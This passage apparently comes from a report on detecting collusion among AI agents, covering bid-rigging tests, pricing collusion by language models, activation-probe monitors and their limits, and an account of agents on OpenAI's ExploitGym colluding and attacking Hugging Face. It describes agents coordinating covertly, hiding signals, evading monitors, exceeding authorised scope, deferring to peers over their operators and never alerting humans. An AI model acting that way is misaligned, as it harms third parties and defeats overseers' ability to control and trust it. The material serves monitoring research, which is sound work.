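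The first test checks for *conditional independence*. Competing firms' bids may rise and fall together because some jobs are expensive for every firm. But once an economist controls for all the cost factors the firms can see, the unexplained part of one firm's bid should be unrelated to the unexplained part of another's. Coordinated bids often fail this test.

The other condition is *exchangeability*, which means that bids depend only on firms' costs, not on who the rivals are. If two competing firms swapped costs, they should also swap bidding behaviour. A firm that bids aggressively against most rivals but less so against one with similar costs violates it.

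Bajari and Ye applied both tests to road-sealing contracts in three Midwestern US states. Their regressions used 450 bids and controlled for each firm's distance from the job, how much of its capacity was in use, its experience in the state and the strength of its rivals. Of the 23 pairs of firms that had both bid in at least four auctions, four failed the independence test and one failed the exchangeability test. At the 5% level, about one failure per test would be expected even if nobody colluded.

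Two pairs of firms stood out, and both included the largest firm. The firms in the first pair had met in 67 auctions, and the unexplained parts of their bids had a correlation of −0.52. This is the pattern expected if one firm bid high whenever the other was supposed to win. The second pair was the one that failed the exchangeability test, and the owners of both firms had been punished for rigging bids in the 1980s.

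Bajari and Ye nevertheless concluded that competition was the better explanation. They asked two experienced contractors what profit margins were realistic and compared their answers with the margins implied by competition and by a cartel between either pair of firms. The cartel models implied margins far above what the contractors considered plausible. Their conclusion therefore relied on industry knowledge that wasn't in the bidding data.

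That knowledge had already prevented false alarms. In an early version of the analysis, many pairs failed the tests. The contractors pointed out that firms familiar with a state's regulations have an advantage there, so the researchers added experience in the state to the regressions. A similar problem could arise if two firms used a quote from the same subcontractor, because their bids would then move together without any agreement.

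Shared blind spots are a hidden factor of this kind for AI agents that run on the same model, so the independence test could flag two loyal code reviewers as colluding.

The tests can also miss a careful cartel. If every firm works out its competitive bid and then submits 1.1 times that amount, all the statistical relationships stay the same and buyers pay 10% more.

Imhof (2017), in *Econometric Tests to Detect Bid-rigging Cartels*, checked how many real colluders the tests would catch. From 1999 to April 2005, all the road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino belonged to a cartel that rigged every contract. They met weekly under a written agreement to decide who would win. The tests should therefore have flagged every pair of firms, but the independence test flagged only 11% and the exchangeability test only 32%.

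Imhof suggests that a competition authority should consider investigating a market when at least half the pairs fail one of the tests. Ticino would have escaped investigation under this rule, because at most 43% of its pairs failed a test. The share would be lower if any pair failed both.

The independence test did much better when Imhof used only auctions that one of the two firms had won, with 69% of pairs failing. But choosing auctions this way can create a correlation between honest firms' bids. One of the two bids has to be low enough to win, so if one firm's bid is high, the other's must be low. The higher recall may therefore come with more false alarms.

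Later methods make fewer assumptions about costs. *Missing Bids* tests whether firms pass up easy profits that a competing firm would take, without assuming that the firms' costs are independent. If raising its bids by 1% would reduce a firm's chance of winning by less than 1%, the firm would earn more by bidding higher. In part of the data, there were so few bids just above the winning ones that winners could have charged slightly more with almost no risk of losing. This is hard to explain if each firm was trying to maximise its own profit.

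### High prices without an agreement

The pattern of bids matters because a high price alone doesn't prove that sellers agreed on it. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, showed how language models can reach high prices independently. They had two agents set prices for competing sellers over 300 periods. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profits, and its main instruction was to maximise long-run profit. The agents couldn't exchange messages, and neither knew that the other seller was using AI.

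An economist can use the demand formula to calculate the prices and profits to expect under competition. With a production cost of 1 per unit, the competitive price is about 1.47, and each seller earns about 22 per period. If one owner controlled both sellers, the most profitable price would be about 1.92, and each seller would earn about 34. But if two independent sellers both charged 1.92, either could cut its price to 1.66 and earn about 41 for one period, while its rival's profit fell to about 20. High prices last only if something discourages each seller from undercutting the other.

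In 42 runs by Fish and colleagues, agents using GPT-4 quickly reached prices above the competitive level. In half of the runs, the agents received a prompt that repeated the importance of profit. In the others, they received a prompt that mentioned that lower prices usually sell more. Prices were much higher with the first prompt, and combined profits were close to the maximum. Some prices went above the level that is best for both sellers, which suggests that the agents were partly just bad at choosing prices. Fish and colleagues found similar results with GPT-5.2 and in auctions.

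The agents behaved as if they expected retaliation. When one cut its price, the other tended to cut its own for several periods. In the plans that the agents wrote for themselves, nearly all the sentences about price wars were about avoiding them. To test whether these plans affected behaviour, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war and let the agent continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices. An operator who has saved an agent's state can run this kind of test, which an economist can't do with human managers.

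Each agent in this experiment was loyal to the seller that employed it, so a search for disloyal agents would find none. The buyers paid more because two agents avoided competing without agreeing to do so. In *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, by contrast, agents with an optional chat channel openly agreed on minimum prices, although nobody had told them to. An authority could prove that agreement from the chat, but the price records alone might look much the same in both experiments.

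Sellers may not need to react to each other to end up charging high prices. *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* presents a mathematical model in which two sellers take advice from the same AI system, whose developer periodically retrains it on the results. If the system is consistent enough, it can learn to recommend high prices to both. An authority would then need to examine the AI system as well as the sellers.

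### Testing joint behaviour over many runs

A single price or vote rarely shows whether agents coordinated, so some detectors look for patterns over many decisions. A common tool is the *permutation test*, which randomly reassigns the agents' names in the records and checks whether the real data differ from the shuffled versions. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, ran this test on the public logs of a small German-language wiki that thousands of agents had used as a message board.

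The first test seemed to show that different agents coordinated their edits, with a p-value of about 0.0005. The program took pairs of edits made to the same page close together in time and counted how many came from two different agents. But it had already discarded every pair from the same agent, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs counted as coordination, and no shuffled version of the data could score higher. Murtuza noticed the mistake because the total number of pairs was identical to the number counted as coordination. After the correction, the test showed that edits by the same agent clustered together.

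Even so, by Murtuza's count, 4,320 edits, or 31.6% of the total, contained messages for other agents. The communication was obvious to anyone who read the pages, but the timing of edits was a poor measure of it.

Agents that belong to different companies are harder to study because no company can inspect the others' models. Tailor's *Audit the Whisper* (2025) addresses this problem by testing the text that a fixed group of agents produces over repeated runs and combining the results into a sequential test. It relies partly on *mutual information*, a measure of how much knowing one thing reveals about another. If two suppliers each win half of all auctions, the mutual information between consecutive winners is zero when knowing one winner doesn't help you predict the next, and one bit when the suppliers always take turns.

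Taking turns isn't proof of collusion either. Bajari and Ye found that firms bid higher when more of their capacity was in use. The difference between a fully booked firm's bid and an idle firm's was about 17% of the job's estimated cost. A supplier that has just won a large contract may therefore lose the next auction without colluding. A detector has to account for capacity in use, as the tests for rigged bids do.

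*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a broader detector for agents that use tools and work for different owners. The detector combines mutual information and a permutation test with measures of unusual wording, timing and tool use. The planned experiments involve procurement, peer review and code review, with colluders that adapt to the detector over several rounds. Ghanem hasn't run them yet, and the paper's results are placeholders, so the detector has no measured recall or false-alarm rate.

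The permutation test in this design assumes that honest agents are interchangeable. A security specialist and a style checker in a code-review team are not interchangeable, so swapping their names would change the data even if both were honest. Ghanem partly deals with this by setting the alarm threshold from the scores of honest runs. For a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold is the score that only 1% of those runs exceed. Guaranteeing that rate takes at least 99 honest runs, and guaranteeing a rate of 0.1% takes at least 999. The guarantee also requires new honest runs to resemble the ones used to set the threshold. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* reports that, for a detector based on activations, the guarantee failed when the prompts were worded differently.

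Even a perfectly designed detector has a limit. Let $\alpha$ be its false-alarm rate, and let $\epsilon$ measure how much the colluders' visible behaviour differs from honest behaviour, with zero meaning that the two look identical. Ghanem uses standard results from information theory to show that

$$\text{recall}\le\alpha+\sqrt{\epsilon/2}.$$

With a 1% false-alarm rate and $\epsilon=0.005$, no detector can catch more than 6% of cases. If the monitor sees only a quarter of the colluders' messages, the limit falls to 3.5% under the paper's simplest assumptions. Over 100 independent rounds, the differences add up to $\epsilon=0.5$, which raises the limit to 51%, though an actual detector might do much worse.

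The limit also restricts the colluders if the monitor can see outcomes as well as messages. A coalition that regularly decides who wins contracts changes the pattern of winners, which increases $\epsilon$ however innocent its messages look. To stay hidden, it has to interfere rarely or make its choices match those that honestly reported costs would produce, and either way it gains less.

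## Looking for collusion in the models' internal activity

A coalition that sends innocent-looking messages and rarely interferes may leave almost nothing for an outside observer to find. An operator that runs the models on its own machines can also examine the agents' activations. In the games of Among Us, probes scored one player at a time. Finding collusion in a working team takes a further step, because the operator doesn't know whether any of its agents collude, or which ones.

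### From one agent's score to a verdict on the group

A model's activations at one point in a text form a long list of numbers, 5,120 of them in Qwen3-32B. Rose and colleagues record this list at the end of an agent's public message. They then train a probe on lists from colluders and from the honest agents in the same conversations. The training produces a direction $d$, which is another list of the same length, chosen so that colluders and honest agents lie as far apart along it as possible. A new agent with activations $z$ gets the score

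$$s=z\cdot d.$$

The probe calculates the score by multiplying each number in $z$ by the matching number in $d$ and adding up the results. For example, if $z$ and $d$ each had two numbers instead of 5,120, activations of (1, 2) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) would give a score of 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. A high score means the agent's internal state resembles that of the colluders in the training data.

The operator could set a threshold and check each agent separately, but the false alarms would add up, as they do when an operator tests every possible pair. A stricter threshold would miss coalitions whose members each look only slightly unusual. It makes more sense to combine the scores and decide between two hypotheses about the whole team:

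$$H_0:\ \text{nobody colludes}\qquad\qquad H_1:\ \text{some unknown subset colludes}.$$

The standard tool is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the observed scores if $H_1$ is true divided by their probability if $H_0$ is true. If honest agents' scores follow a bell curve around 0 and colluders' scores follow one around 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, then a colluder is about 49 times as likely as an honest agent to produce a score of 2.8. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that when both hypotheses are this specific, no test with the same false-alarm rate catches more cases than a threshold on the likelihood ratio.

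The hypothesis that some unknown subset colludes is much less specific. Five agents can form 26 coalitions of two or more, and the operator doesn't know how much collusion raises the scores. A detector can calculate the ratio for every coalition and use the largest, or it can average the ratios. Neither method is guaranteed to be the best. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best for every coalition size and signal strength, and they think there probably isn't one.

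Suppose one team of four agents has scores of 3.0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and another has 1.8, 1.7, 0.1 and 0.0. Peak Suspicion uses only the highest score, so it ranks the first team as more suspicious. Deception Split subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, so it ranks the second team higher, at 1.7 to 1.5. Peak Suspicion suits coalitions with one conspicuous member, while Deception Split suits pairs that are equally conspicuous.

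The same trade-off applies to combining an agent's scores over time. The highest score so far is the best evidence if the agent colludes rarely but gives a strong signal when it does, while the sum of its scores is better if it colludes constantly with a weak signal.

### Scanning for a coalition of unknown size

Deception Split assumes that exactly two of four agents collude. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, published in November 2026, Mohsin and Rahman remove this assumption with a scan statistic. For each suspected set $C$, they compare the mean score inside the set, $\bar s_C$, with the mean score of the remaining agents, $\bar s_{\text{rest}}$:

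$$S(C)=\frac{\bar s_C-\bar s_{\text{rest}}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{|C|}+\dfrac{1}{|\text{rest}|}}}.$$

Here $|C|$ and $|\text{rest}|$ are the numbers of agents in the two groups. The denominator lowers the score for a given gap when one group is small, such as a single agent, because a small group's average varies more by chance. The set with the largest $S(C)$ is the suspected coalition, and that $S(C)$ is the team's risk score.

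Suppose five code reviewers have scores of 0.2, 0.1, 2.8, 3.1 and 0.3. The most suspicious set of any given size consists of the highest scorers, so the scan has to check only four sets instead of all 30 that leave at least one reviewer out.

| Suspected set | Mean inside | Mean outside | Gap | $S(C)$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3.1 | 3.10 | 0.85 | 2.25 | 2.01 |
| 3.1, 2.8 | 2.95 | 0.20 | 2.75 | 3.01 |
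| 3.1, 2.8, 0.3 | 2.07 | 0.15 | 1.92 | 2.10 |
| 3.1, 2.8, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.60 | 0.10 | 1.50 | 1.34 |

The pair scoring 2.8 and 3.1 gives the maximum, about 3.0. With 20 agents, the shortcut reduces the search from more than a million sets to 19.

This scan is also a likelihood-ratio test. Rose and colleagues show that if the scores are independent and follow bell curves with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio for a coalition of $k$ among $n$ agents is

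$$\frac{k(n-k)}{2n\sigma^2}\,(\bar s_C-\bar s_{\text{rest}})^2,$$

which is the same as $S(C)^2/2\sigma^2$. With $\sigma=1$, the pair in the example has a ratio of about 93. This doesn't mean that the odds of collusion are 93 to 1, because the scan picked the pair after seeing the scores. Every honest team has a highest scorer too. One with the unremarkable scores −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 reaches an $S$ of 1.37, so the operator has to set the threshold from honest runs. The scan would also miss a team in which all five collude and score equally high, because it compares agents only with their own colleagues.

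### How well the probes did on NARCBench

Rose and colleagues built NARCBench, a benchmark with three tiers, to test their statistical framework, HELIOS. In Core, a committee of four agents chooses between two options in one of 50 scenarios, which range from organ transplants to audits. Two of the agents agree in private to push the worse option. Transfer has 72 runs across six other kinds of teamwork, including code review, stock analysis and news writing. Stego has 20 blackjack sessions with collusion and 20 without. The colluders invent a new code before each session and use it to hide signals in ordinary table talk.

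The researchers trained each probe only on Core, then applied it to the other tiers. Besides Peak Suspicion and Deception Split, they tested three other ways of combining evidence from the group. The Asymmetry Probe is a classifier that uses the spread and average of the scores. Sorted Concatenation orders the agents by score and feeds all their activations to a classifier. Activation Alignment measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another, without using the learned direction.

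| Model | Transfer, best method | Hidden signals, best method | Hidden signals, worst method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

All figures are AUROCs. The best method for detecting hidden signals reached 0.99 to 1.00 on every model, but it was not always the same method. On GPT-OSS-20B, Activation Alignment scored 0.99 and Deception Split scored 0.40. On Qwen3-32B's Transfer runs, Activation Alignment was no better than guessing (0.48), while Deception Split was the best of the five methods. An operator has to choose a method before knowing which will work, so the "best method" columns are somewhat optimistic.

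Peak Suspicion had an AUROC of 1.00 on the six code-review scenarios with both Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B. The honest reviewers in these runs almost always found the planted flaw themselves, so the probes were detecting attempts that mostly failed.

Collusion in the Transfer scenarios was harder to detect in larger teams. With eight Qwen3-32B agents, two of them colluders, Deception Split's AUROC on Transfer fell to 0.58, compared with 0.88 in teams of four. Detection of hidden signals stayed close to perfect. Even in small teams, Transfer remains difficult at a strict threshold. When Mohsin and Rahman ran the released NARCBench code and pooled the Transfer scenarios, the best method for each model caught only 17–23% of collusion at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

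Rose and colleagues also asked language models to find the blackjack colluders from the table talk. Qwen3-32B caught 1 of 20, with no false alarms. Claude Sonnet 5, given no guidance, flagged all 40 sessions, including the honest ones. After the researchers described the threat and added examples of similar games, it caught all 20 with no false alarms. In Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, a news article from September 2026, co-author Carissa Cullen says that Claude Sonnet 5 "did not produce useful results", which is true only of the version with no guidance.

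An operator would rarely have such good examples, so Rose and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 5 examples from Core, the probes' training data. It then caught 11 of 20, still with no false alarms. The probes clearly did better when both methods drew on the same data, although 20 honest sessions are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A detector that flags 14% of honest sessions would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 20.

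### Repairing agents instead of removing them

A detector doesn't need examples of collusion if it knows what normal activations look like. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, use this approach in a detector called AcMAS. They record activations from the model's final layer during honest work, scale each list to the same length and average them. If $\mu$ is this average and $h$ is an agent's current activations, the agent's distance from normal is

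$$\delta=1-\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}\cdot\mu.$$

AcMAS flags the agent if $\delta$ exceeds 0.12. It scores each agent separately, so it doesn't need a map of who talks to whom. This helps in asynchronous teams, where agents work at their own pace, without common rounds of discussion for a graph-based detector to follow.

Xu and colleagues compared AcMAS with G-Safeguard and BlindGuard, the message-reading detectors described earlier, using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. AcMAS averaged 0.94 in synchronous teams and 0.93 in asynchronous ones. They report 0.72 and 0.38 for the other two detectors, but the synchronous figure is close to G-Safeguard's average alone, while the asynchronous figure matches the average of both detectors. G-Safeguard alone averaged about 0.43 in asynchronous teams, so AcMAS's advantage there is still large.

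AcMAS had a false-alarm rate of 4–7%, which is too high for automatic punishment when compromised agents are rare. But its response to an alarm is milder than removal. It shifts the agent's activations part of the way back to normal,

$$\tilde h=h+\lambda(\mu-h),$$

and has the agent write its response again. The strength $\lambda$ rises from 0 at a distance of 0.12 to 1 at a distance of 0.35, so an agent at a distance of 0.20 moves about 35% of the way. At full strength, the average replaces the agent's own activations at that layer, which would leave little of what made its response specific to its job.

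Without a defence, 85–91% of the attacks succeeded. With AcMAS, 2–5% succeeded, and the teams completed 98% of their tasks on average, compared with 83% for teams that used G-Safeguard to isolate suspects. The difference was largest in a question-answering team whose five agents each did a different step. It completed 96% of its tasks when AcMAS repaired suspects and 68% when G-Safeguard isolated them. A task counted as completed if the team produced a final answer, whether or not it was correct, but Xu and colleagues report that repair also restored the answers' accuracy.

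The attacks in these tests were disguised instructions, manipulated tools and poisoned memories. None involved agents that had agreed to collude, so the results show that AcMAS can find agents under an outsider's influence but not whether it can find a coalition. Because the average has to match the kind of task, the detector also gets worse when the team moves to a new one, until the operator adds 50–100 honest examples. Xu and colleagues leave open how well it would work against attackers who shift the activations gradually.

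### Agents that received the instruction and refused

In NARCBench, all of the colluders and none of the honest agents had been instructed to collude. A probe could therefore score perfectly by detecting the instruction, even if it couldn't tell whether the agent had decided to follow it. Mohsin and Rahman tested for this by adding agents that received the instruction and refused.

They reused the 50 committee scenarios with Qwen3-14B, in groups of three to eight agents, and built a second task around code review. The refusers got the same instruction and private invitation as the colluders, plus a note saying that they had decided not to take part. Nearly all of them then turned down the invitation in private.

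The published NARCBench method couldn't distinguish colluders from refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The code for AcMAS wasn't available, so Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt its detection step from the description. Their version flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. It also flagged 76% of agents that had private instructions to coordinate honestly, compared with 19% of agents with no private instructions.

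A probe can learn to classify refusers as honest if its training data include them. Mohsin and Rahman trained one with refusers and several other kinds of innocent agents as honest examples. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly (AUROC 1.00) and, at a 1% false-alarm rate, caught 86% of collusion attempts before the vote.

But the refusers' prompts included a note that the colluders' prompts lacked, so the probe could have been detecting an instruction without a note. To check, the researchers kept the agents' public messages, deleted the instruction and the private conversation from the context, and recomputed the activations. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. The same test gave 0.75 on code review, 0.77 with Qwen3-32B and 0.80 with Mistral-Small-24B. These results suggest that most, but not all, of the signal comes from the instruction.

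Deleting part of the context also gives the probe inputs unlike those it was trained on, which could lower its score for an unrelated reason. But other results support the researchers' explanation. In some runs, the colluders ignored their instruction, made no private deal and didn't vote for the target. The probe still flagged 59% of these runs, compared with 90% of those where the colluders acted. A live version of the alarm usually went off in the same round that the instruction arrived.

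The scan statistic has the same weakness. It identified the members of each coalition almost perfectly without being given their number, but Mohsin and Rahman point out that it was mostly identifying the agents that had received the instruction.

### What NARCBench's own controls rule out

Rose and colleagues had anticipated that a probe might learn something superficial about the prompts, so they varied the names, the wording and the type of private channel. They also gave some honest agents a forceful style so that the probe wouldn't mistake forcefulness for collusion. They put the instruction to collude in the part of the prompt that sets up an agent's role, and made the final question identical for all four agents. A control probe trained to separate two random halves of the honest agents failed, as it should.

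These precautions make it unlikely that the probes depend on a particular phrase. But the probes could still be detecting the instruction to collude, because a model's activations at the end of a message depend on everything in its context, including the set-up. The control probe can't rule this out, because neither half of the honest agents was instructed to collude.

Another precaution made the problem harder to notice. The audit kept only the 36 of Core's 50 collusion runs in which agents coordinated successfully. This made the labels cleaner, but it also removed the agents that had an instruction and didn't act on it.

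Rose and colleagues describe the signal as the way an agent represents its role, which is compatible with what Mohsin and Rahman found. The disagreement is about what a high AUROC means for an operator. A detector that responds to the instruction can still be useful if someone has put the instruction into an agent's input without the operator's knowledge. If a code reviewer refuses such an instruction, the operator would want to know about the attack. But removing that reviewer would be a mistake, because it has just shown that it can resist.

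### The vote and the public record

Mohsin and Rahman identify two other ways test results can mislead. One is scoring a conversation after the vote. If a run counts as collusion only when every colluder votes for the target, a detector can succeed by looking only at the votes. A rule that flagged any run with a vote for the target had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. The AUROC of language-model judges that read the conversation fell from 0.97 after the vote to 0.67 before it. Scoring every attempt before the vote, including those that fail, avoids this problem. In the committee experiment, 588 of 1,000 attempts failed.

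Mohsin and Rahman believe that NARCBench's Core tier has this problem. The paper by Rose and colleagues is inconsistent about when the activations are taken. It describes averaging them over the three rounds of discussion before the vote, but elsewhere describes taking them when the agents submit their final recommendations.

Comparisons with text monitors can also mislead because colluders may not state their position publicly. In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. To test how well a text monitor could do, Mohsin and Rahman had a language model label the option each message supported, then trained a classifier on every agent's position in every round. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught only 5% of the committee attempts, compared with 36% of those on code review.

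The best probe caught 77% of the committee attempts in which no colluder argued publicly. A large part of its advantage over reading the public record comes from the instruction, which affects the activations but doesn't appear in that record. The silent attempts succeeded only about 14% of the time, compared with about 78% for attempts in which a colluder argued openly. A monitor that missed all the silent attempts would therefore miss most of the attempts but only 19% of the successful ones.

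A detector can score well using only simple features of the messages. A classifier given only the length and number of an agent's messages, its place in the speaking order and the size of the committee distinguished colluders from ordinary honest agents with an AUROC of 0.88. Its AUROC fell to 0.54 when the honest agents were refusers. Without the comparison with refusers, a researcher could easily mistake a difference in message length for evidence about intentions.

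### Reading the decision itself

The activations do contain some information about whether an agent has decided to collude. To isolate it, Mohsin and Rahman instructed another set of agents to collude but told them the choice was theirs. Of these, 1,802 joined and 560 refused. A probe trained to distinguish the two groups can't succeed by detecting the instruction, because every agent received it. The table compares this probe with the best one trained on instructed colluders.

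| Comparison (AUROC) | Best probe trained on instructed colluders | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---:|---:|
| Colluders and refusers, full context | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and refusers, instruction deleted | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents that chose to join and agents that chose to refuse | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The probe trained on free choices keeps more of its signal without the instruction, but it is not yet a good monitor. Its best version caught 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Its worst false alarms came from honest agents that had agreed on something in private, so it may partly detect private agreement of any kind. Adding more examples of agents that joined didn't improve it.

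A similar experiment with a single model also suggests that unprompted behaviour makes good training data. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared lies that Llama-3.1-70B told because the prompt asked for them with lies it told because the situation gave it a reason to. Probes trained on unprompted deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception, while probes trained on instructed deception reached at most 0.918 on unprompted deception.

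The difference is partly due to the test sets, because instructed deception was easier to detect with any probe. The transferred probes were 98% as accurate in one direction, and 96% in the other, as a probe trained and tested on the same kind of deception. The gap was much larger in a finer test, where probes trained on instructed deception recognised only 16% of unprompted fabrications and 39% of unprompted omissions as such. Luikham studied only one model and relied on a language model to judge which of its unprompted answers were deceptive.

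### A goal with no instruction

A hidden adversary may have its goal in its weights, with no instruction to find. Mohsin and Rahman built such agents by training a copy of the model on replies from colluders that had carried out their plan, with the instruction deleted. They trained another copy on replies from honest agents, then gave all the agents the same honest prompt. In a pilot, the agents with the implanted goal voted for the target 96% of the time, while the agents trained on honest replies never did.

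The probe trained on instructed colluders distinguished the agents with the implanted goal from those trained on honest replies, with an AUROC of 0.995. Its AUROC was still 0.991 on messages the agents wrote before any of them had argued for the target in public. A classifier trained on the public messages of these same agents reached 0.81. These results are the strongest evidence that the probes detect more than an instruction.

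The ranking was excellent, but the threshold set for 1% false alarms on the original data produced many more here. At that threshold, the probe flagged every run with the implanted goal, along with 21% of the runs with agents trained on honest replies and 28% of those with the unmodified model. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the runs with the implanted goal. An operator would have to reset either threshold using honest runs of its own team of agents.

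Another possible explanation for the 0.995 is that training on colluders' replies left traces of how those replies sounded, and the probe responds to these traces instead of a goal. The test also covered only ten scenarios and one training run for each kind of agent.

Mohsin and Rahman think their probes mostly detect an active goal that the agent hasn't refused, wherever the goal came from. They also removed the probe's direction from colluders' activations while the agents wrote. Collusion then succeeded 26% of the time instead of 41%, while removing a random direction made no real difference. Adding the direction to refusers didn't make them collude. The models seem to use this part of their activity when they collude, but it isn't enough to cause collusion.

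Agents that know about a monitor can reduce its recall at a fixed threshold. In one test, recall fell from 87% to 71% after a warning about the monitor, and to 55% when the colluders also had orders to evade detection.

### Collusion that nobody asked for

It is still unclear whether these probes can detect emergent collusion. Rose and colleagues applied theirs to the experiment in which a software bug kept two agents from checking each other's work properly. Sorted Concatenation had an AUROC of 0.73 and Activation Alignment had 0.64, but the other three methods were no better than guessing. These scores are hard to interpret because many of the rounds counted as collusion may have been honest mistakes, which a probe that responded only to intentions should not have flagged.

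Mohsin and Rahman tested their probe on published conversations from the same kind of experiment and got an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. A simple word-count classifier reached 0.89, because the agents in those conversations discussed their collusion openly. Rose and colleagues had generated their own conversations with a different model and found hardly any open discussion of collusion. Text monitors and probes may therefore fail in different cases, even within one experiment, which is a reason to use both.

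Rose and colleagues also set up a shared message board where an agent could find a request for help with an exploit and post a solution for others. The best method, Deception Split, had an AUROC of 0.74, but this figure is very uncertain. Only four agents posted a solution in 1,152 runs with four agents each. The probe had also been trained on a different model, so the researchers had to shorten the activations to fit it.

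## Large groups of agents that colluded without being told to

Unprompted collusion can be hard to produce in an experiment, as Rose and colleagues found with their shared message board. But in 2026, hundreds of agents colluded at once without being told to during routine work at OpenAI, and Google DeepMind recorded a smaller unprompted case in an experiment on teamwork.

### How 1,200 isolated agents formed a coalition

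In early July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must attack a test program through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. According to METR, which investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, about 1,200 of them found a shared place to leave messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within five days, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

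Most of the collusion started with tasks the agents couldn't do. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be attacked through the specified flaw. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they could work on a task.

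The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible, and its first message asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After about ten hours, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The founder gave it a file of notes, and it became the group's main coordinator. It reasoned that it should delegate the work instead of keeping it all, and it sent out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Other agents split these up and passed them on. When METR sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received work traceable to this coordinator.

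Some of the group's experiments could ruin an agent's chances on its own task, so recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left or believed they were already disqualified. One agent with a very large budget hesitated before agreeing, and wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Coalition advantage, which compares the regret of members and outsiders, could miss a coalition like this because some of its members gave up their own reward for the others.

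The whole project rested on the agents' mistaken belief that an automated scorer would check both their answers and how they had obtained them. OpenAI had set up no check on how answers were obtained. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but because of this belief they didn't simply submit it. Their search for information about the scorer led to the attack on Hugging Face.

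The coordinator may have mattered less than its hundreds of assignments suggest. METR had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The system labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, but only 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. An agent could have several motives, and METR didn't have time to check the labels carefully. The main coordinator of the earlier work also wasn't a leader of the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack, most of them apparently without being ordered to.

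The group was not always well organised either. Agents could put a hold on a shared resource or veto another agent's plan, but one agent announced a risky step and allowed only about 40 seconds for objections. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents adopted digital signatures. At least one agent then acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Nobody had prompted the agents to collude, but training had made collusion more likely. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool. When it reviewed past training, it found rare cases in which agents had communicated through improvised channels outside the tool and training had then reinforced it. In one training run for the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious forms, such as sharing data with other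 agents, rose sharply. The model had also been in training while agents were using an earlier message board.

In Nakamura and colleagues' terms, this is emergent collusion. METR reports that each agent was instructed to use only the specified flaw. However, agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions too. The exact prompt would help settle how far the agents departed from their instructions, but OpenAI's report leaves it out, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

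### What agents wrote when they knew they were out of bounds

Many agents recognised that the attack had nothing to do with their assignment. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. METR describes one agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but continued to use its unauthorised access. A third asked the board for permission to email a researcher about a private dataset. A leading participant in the attack vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the third agent obeyed.

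The agents in this last example asked one another, not OpenAI, for permission. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one. Some thought reporting wasn't their task. Others saw no easy way to reach anyone, though they didn't look for one, and some treated the message board as the proper authority.

### Who noticed, and when

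Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's report.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board. | Agents continued to use the board. |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to ExploitGym agents that were using a message board. | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. |
| 4–5 July | Agent activity made a shared service fail, and responders found that agents had taken control of it. | OpenAI replaced the service and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents started new boards the next day. |
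| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack. | OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask about its own data. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to evidence that its own agents were involved. | OpenAI stopped the test, informed Hugging Face and went public on 21 July. |

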